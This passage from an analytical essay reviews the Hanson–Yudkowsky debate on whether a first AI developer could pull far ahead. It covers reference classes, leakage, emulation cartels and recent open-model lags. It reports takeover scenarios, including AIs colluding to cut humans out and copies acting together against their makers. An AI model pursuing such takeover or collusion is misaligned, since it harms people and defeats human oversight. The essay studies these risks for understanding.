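He didn't explain how he had arrived at these odds, but Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule of thumb, gives similar ones. Under this rule, if a pattern has held *n* times and never failed, the chance that it will hold again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the jump to humans set the pattern, and farming and industry each repeated it, then *n* is 2 and the chance of failure is a quarter. If farming set the pattern and only industry repeated it, then *n* is 1 and the chance of failure is a third.

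Laplace's rule makes sense only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results you have no reason to treat any of them differently. This year's Christmas shopping, for example, is roughly exchangeable with last year's. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* argued that outside views depend on this condition, which is hard to justify for rare and complicated events. The same commenter saw no justification for an inside view of such events either. If self-improving AI differs from farming and industry as much as Yudkowsky believes, the condition fails, and Hanson's odds are too favourable to his series.

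Yudkowsky's class is even smaller. In the 2008 debate he compared AI only with the dawn of life. In 2010 he said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would include the beginning of life and the beginning of human design. He concluded from these that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". Neither event has a growth rate that can be compared with the other's, so he has no equivalent of Hanson's table of doubling times.

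The way he chose his cases also weakens his lesson. Anyone who considers only the greatest breaks in history will find that forecasts of continuity failed every time. Those forecasts would have been right for the vast number of inventions over the same period that changed very little. Hanson's list has the same fault, but he uses it mainly to estimate the size of a jump, and a list of jumps is at least suitable evidence for that.

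Yudkowsky predicted in 2010 that people would choose the class after seeing what happened. They would compare AI to the origin of life if one AI quickly left everyone else behind, and to farming if the whole economy sped up.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky proposed to stop looking for a single class. The returns on past investments in thinking had followed curves of many shapes. In chess, each doubling of computing power lets a given program search roughly the same number of moves further ahead and raises its rating by a steady amount. Better programs helped much more. By his figures, a later program on an ordinary computer outscored IBM's Deep Blue by about 500 rating points with a fifth of the computing power. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

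Yudkowsky argued that it makes no sense to count how often each shape occurs, as if each new technology's shape were drawn at random. The cases are compatible, because each shows what happened when people added a particular input, such as hardware, better methods or more researchers. A good theory of AI progress would have to fit all of them. Such a theory would use far more evidence than either list of transitions, but it would also need many more parameters, and he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

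## Whether the first to make a transition leaves the rest behind

The choice of past events affects predictions about who gains from a transition even more than predictions about how fast growth becomes. Hanson sees a trend toward wider sharing. Our form of life left no trace of any other on Earth, and no other primate got a share of what humans gained. The gains from farming and industry spread more widely, so he expects the gains from AI to spread too. Yudkowsky gives little weight to farming and industry. His main cases are the first replicator and the human brain, and both took over completely.

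A short exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky in November 2008 showed how their views differed. Hanson had just described a brilliant team of inventors who never got far ahead of anyone. Yudkowsky asked how that case differed from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred", and added that he didn't mean farming or industry.

### Why Hanson expects the gains to spread

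Hanson uses the term "transition inequality" for how much more the first movers gain than everyone else. *Outside View of Singularity* gives three reasons why this inequality has shrunk with each transition.

One is that the economy now doubles within fewer human generations. Suppose the first movers keep their advantage for one doubling time, and their numbers grow 1 percent more per generation than everyone else's. With generations of 25 years and the doubling times of Hanson's preferred curve (15 years for industry), they gain this much on the rest:

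| Era | Generations per doubling | First movers' relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 9,000 | more than 10^38-fold |
| Farming | 36 | 1.4-fold |
| Industry | 0.6 | 1.006-fold |

In the hunting era, nobody else would be left. Hanson warned that this reason depends on how long a generation is, and software could reverse it. If an AI could copy itself every hour, a month would contain about 720 generations, and the same 1 percent gain per generation would compound to a 1,300-fold gain.

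He is more confident in the other two reasons. The first of these is leakage, the spread of an innovation from its first holder to others. Species can't pass brain improvements to each other, so our ancestors' improvements could spread only as humans themselves spread. But people can pass innovations to each other by copying, trading and talking. In 2013 Hanson went further and argued that the transitions to humans, farming and industry all seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. A reader of the 2008 post objected that nobody can easily reverse-engineer code on a private server, whereas a neighbour can see how a farmer works.

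Hanson's remaining reason is that people who depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the industrial transition but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, with which it traded heavily. Western Europe as a whole gained far more relative to outsiders.

The trend is less clear than Hanson makes it sound. In IEEE Spectrum, he says that farming communities soon made up most of the world's population, which could mean that hunters took up farming or that farmers replaced them. Ancient DNA suggests that in much of Europe, farmers whose ancestors came from what is now Turkey mostly replaced the hunters. Industry did spread, but European empires ruled much of the world before it had spread far. A transition can therefore look very unequal after fifty years even if it looks widely shared after two centuries, and Hanson expects the next one to take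 only a few years.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson challenged the idea of a sudden takeover by imagining a company, UberTool, that improves its tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that he would want to see an innovation on the scale of the human brain. He would also distrust a company that talked about return on investment, since people who really believed in their UberTool wouldn't act that way.

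The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which spent years using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

According to Hanson, most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as key insights, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart's team failed for lack of a few key insights, and he doubted that it would have helped much if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software.

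Engelbart's case is good evidence that a head start on a powerful technology doesn't necessarily make a team powerful. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because Engelbart demonstrated his inventions in public and never tried to take over anything. It also can't show what happens when the tool itself does the inventing.

### What makes a lead large

In *Friendliness Factors*, a post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson tried to put the question in ordinary business terms. If several firms race to make the next lawnmower or phone, how much better will the best one be than the others? He listed fifteen factors, of which these matter most for AI:

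| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|
| Leaks: rivals learn about each other's work | Smaller |
| Shared standards: rivals can use what leaks | Smaller |
| Interdependence: firms buy inputs from each other | Smaller, since suppliers gain too |
| Cumulative advantage: winning once helps a firm win again | Larger |
| Lumpy design: quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger |
| Grabbing first: a resource is cheap to seize and defend | Larger |

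With more competitors, the leader tends to be closer to the runner-up but further ahead of the average firm. Suppose the quality of firms' products follows a bell curve. With three firms, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations ahead of both the second-best and the average firm. With a hundred, it is only 0.36 ahead of the second-best but 2.5 ahead of the average. A crowded race can therefore have several close leaders and still leave most competitors far behind.

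Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. He also pointed out that many people can use the same design, but if one AI takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, it can keep other AIs out.

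Hanson and Yudkowsky worked from the same list but still disagreed, because Hanson expected AI to be built from many small parts and its advances to spread to competitors, while Yudkowsky expected the leader's advantages to compound.

### People as chimpanzees

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two observers arguing about the first humans also discuss who would share the gains. The Skeptic expects chimpanzees to do nearly as well as humans because the two species share about 95 percent of their DNA. The Skeptic adds that trade should benefit both sides even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, as the economist David Ricardo showed. The Believer replies that nothing a chimpanzee could give in return would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

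The reply is sound economics. If a human can gather ten baskets of fruit in an hour, a chimpanzee who brings five saves the human half an hour. But if training, supervising and paying the chimpanzee takes forty minutes, the human has no reason to trade, whatever else the human could do with the time.

Hanson accepted that little could pass from humans to chimpanzees and asked what would create a similar barrier in future. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious: a self-improving AI would advance mainly by rewriting its own thinking algorithms, and less by getting better hardware. Even if many AIs sold such improvements to each other, people could not install better algorithms or faster neurons, so their position relative to AI would be roughly that of chimpanzees relative to humans.

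He is right about the algorithms, but the comparison works less well for what they produce. People take medicines they could never have invented, and an AI that speaks their language can tell them how to use its inventions. In 2011 Hanson added that humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate culture, which chimpanzees had too little capacity to do. People already have that capacity, so they may not face the same barrier. But even if people can use an AI's inventions, the AI may not offer them, and people may have nothing it wants in return.

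### Whether AIs would learn from each other

Hanson replied to the chimpanzee comparison with what he considered the key question. He asked why, in a society like ours with one or more AIs, one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others, and why even an unfriendly AI would go to war when it could trade on those discoveries.

Yudkowsky answered that AIs would be built too differently. If two of them see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 rarely bought ready-made knowledge for their systems because they found it easier to let each system learn from scratch.

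Hanson thought this was typical of a young technology. Some early cars ran on steam and others on petrol, and inventors tried sending mail through pneumatic tubes. As a technology matures, most producers settle on a common design, and those who keep an unusual one become marginal. If AI developers used similar architectures and improved their systems mainly by adding content, the whole sector might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead of the others.

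How far the first team gets ahead depends largely on how many insights matter. If only one matters, the team that has it leads all the others, but if two teams each have thirty insights that the other lacks, neither has much of an advantage. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would make it only about a million times as powerful, which he thought was far too little to take over the world.

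Sharing in AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Most leading language models have broadly similar designs and are trained on much of the same text, and developers can train one model on another's written answers. Yudkowsky was partly right too, since developers still can't directly move a skill from the internals of one model into a model with a different design.

### Copies that act as a cartel

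In Shulman's scenario, a leading government could also pull ahead by copying a few loyal people millions of times. An ordinary cartel tends to collapse because each member can profit by cheating the others. The copies would start with identical aims, and the government could test their loyalty and regularly replace them from saved versions before their aims drifted apart. Shulman wrote that this would allow cartels of unprecedented "cohesion and scale".

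Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He also thought firms would choose people to copy for their skills and sanity, and that fanatical loyalty would be rare among them. Shulman answered that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to private firms. When Hanson compared these fears to *Dr. Strangelove* and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible, the economist James Miller replied that he did.

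They also disagreed about whether cheap workers would help the leader stay ahead. Suppose the leader can run an emulated engineer for $10 an hour when human engineers earn $100. Yudkowsky thought the leader could do research at a tenth of its rivals' cost. Hanson objected that the leader could rent the same engineer out for $100 an hour, so using it for research effectively costs $100 an hour too.

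Hanson's objection holds if the firm can rent out as many engineers as it likes at that wage. But if it is the only firm with millions of them, renting them all out would drive the wage down. It would earn more by holding many back, and an extra engineer for its own research would then cost it little more than $10. Miller made a better argument on Hanson's side, that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. This works only if the rival can catch up before the leader moves out of reach.

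Developers already run huge numbers of copies of the same language model. Shulman's other condition, that somebody can check what the copies want, is much harder to meet. If nobody can check, the copies might still act together, but not on behalf of the project that made them.

### The odds, and how both positions changed

In 2008, Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-written AI would rise suddenly and without warning, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent. These estimates don't cover Shulman's cartel, in which a group of AIs takes control together, or a single AI whose rise everyone can watch for years.

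Hanson's number was low partly because he thought a takeover required so much growth. He reasoned that there are almost ten billion people, so an AI able to defeat them all would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person, and it would start far below one person's capacity. He put the total growth required at over twenty factors of ten. Yudkowsky didn't accept that such growth would have to happen in a week. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before it could build advanced nanotechnology. He also said that a rise lasting two years would support his argument just as well.

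Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards. The debate mainly left many more people undecided. Hanson argued that secrets leak in every industry, and Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency spends more on keeping its secrets and succeeds.

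Hanson's view of concentration has hardly changed since. In May 2015 he proposed a study of AI, described in an Open Philanthropy document, that would assume no one actor dominates. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away and that progress was unlikely to come in big lumps. He has also argued that a sudden takeover needs an advance that is very large, very general and secret for a long time, and that each of these properties is rare. If one advance in ten had each property, and the properties were independent, only one in a thousand would have all three. They may not be independent, though, because a very powerful advance gives its owner more reason to keep it secret.

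Hanson's forecasts of speed have become more cautious. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 post in which he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had expected a transition of a few years at most and a doubling time of a week to a month. A slower transition would give rivals more time to copy the leader.

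Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic. In April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes him as saying that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI want what its makers intend. Kraus was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book holds that life on Earth will end if the major AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything.

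In 2008 much of the debate was about whether one project could gain a large lead over the others. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it makes little difference to people which company is ahead, or by how much.

### How far apart developers are now

The lead among the largest developers changed quickly between March 2024 and June 2026, and no developer kept it throughout. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic's models released in March and June 2024 improved significantly on OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, surpassed them. By June 2026 Anthropic led again, though on a different index.

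Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a stricter test of leakage. The first one to match GPT-4 came more than a year after it, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after o1-preview.

Later estimates include those of the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, and one in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), based on a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. For hacking and other cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports others from the British government's AI institute.

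| Published | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | General ability (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities (Semafor) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are short, and the open models are useful as well as good at tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's January 2025 model, but that by August 2026 the best open models could do many of the same coding tasks as the closed ones.

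The real lags are probably longer, because the estimates cover only released models. Tech Jack Solutions attributes this caveat to Epoch AI. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the true lag is seven months. A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. In June 2026 the best open model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that OpenAI had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

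Some of the leakage happens because companies sell access to their models. A rival can send a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. A company could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, as UberTool does with its tools, but it would lose a lot of revenue. Today's short lags therefore result partly from the leaders' need for customers. They are weaker evidence about a leader that expected to gain more from using its AI than from selling it.

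Hardware doesn't spread as easily as ideas do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A Chinese company that learned everything its American rival knew but had a tenth of the computing power could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. These restrictions can slow the spread of AI between countries, but not between American companies.

Whether a four-month lag matters also depends on how fast everyone is growing. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be if both sides grew at the same rate.

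| Capability doubles every | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.6 percent |
| Year | 26 percent |
| Month | 16-fold |
| Week | about 165,000-fold |

Hanson's argument about generations assumes that a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of the doubling time. The lag would then shrink as growth sped up, and the leader's margin would stay about the same. This is plausible for ideas, which rivals could copy faster with their own AI, but less plausible for chip factories and export licences. The present lags therefore support Hanson at present growth rates, but if growth became much faster and the lags stayed the same, the leader could get much further ahead.

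### The lead of AI over people

Even if AIs shared everything with each other, people could fall behind all of them. Yudkowsky made this point in a December 2008 comment on one of Hanson's last posts in the main debate. He thought it was much easier to argue that no AI would race ahead of other AIs than to argue that AIs as a group would not race ahead of people. He said that AIs with no built-in concern for human life could all gain by agreeing to cut "statue-slow" humans out of the system. He returned to the point at the end of the 2011 debate, pointing at his own head as an example of a brain that nobody could upgrade.

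Distillation allows a company to catch up with a rival's AI in months, but it doesn't make the people who work there any more capable. The faster improvements spread among AIs, the sooner all of them might be ahead of us.

Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves. He argued that robbing or killing people would threaten those institutions, so AIs would have a selfish reason not to do it. He also questioned why AIs that nobody had specially designed to be friendly should be completely selfish. In the same discussion, he suggested that developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did. Insurers would then insist on tests and slow development where necessary.

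The argument from institutions has some force, since members of a group that breaks its promises to outsiders may find it harder to trust each other. But history has many exceptions. European settlers in North America upheld property law among themselves while taking land from Indigenous people. They could do both because everyone knew who belonged to which group, and it would be at least as easy to tell people from AIs.

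People could also lose power without any AI turning against them. Myerson (2026) warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI's economic gains may come with a concentration of global power that undermines vital political institutions. He thinks caution is most needed in the leading nations that adopt AI first. Competition between AI companies might limit how much power any one of them gets, but it would not by itself give power to everyone else.

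Hanson's best suggestion for softening a race was that rivals buy shares in each other, so that the losers also profit when one of them wins. This could also work for people, who can own part of an AI company without understanding what its machines are doing. Their shares would pay as long as courts enforced their claims and the AIs obeyed the courts. Whether the AIs would obey depends on what they want and how much they still need people, and the spread of discoveries from one AI to another doesn't determine either.
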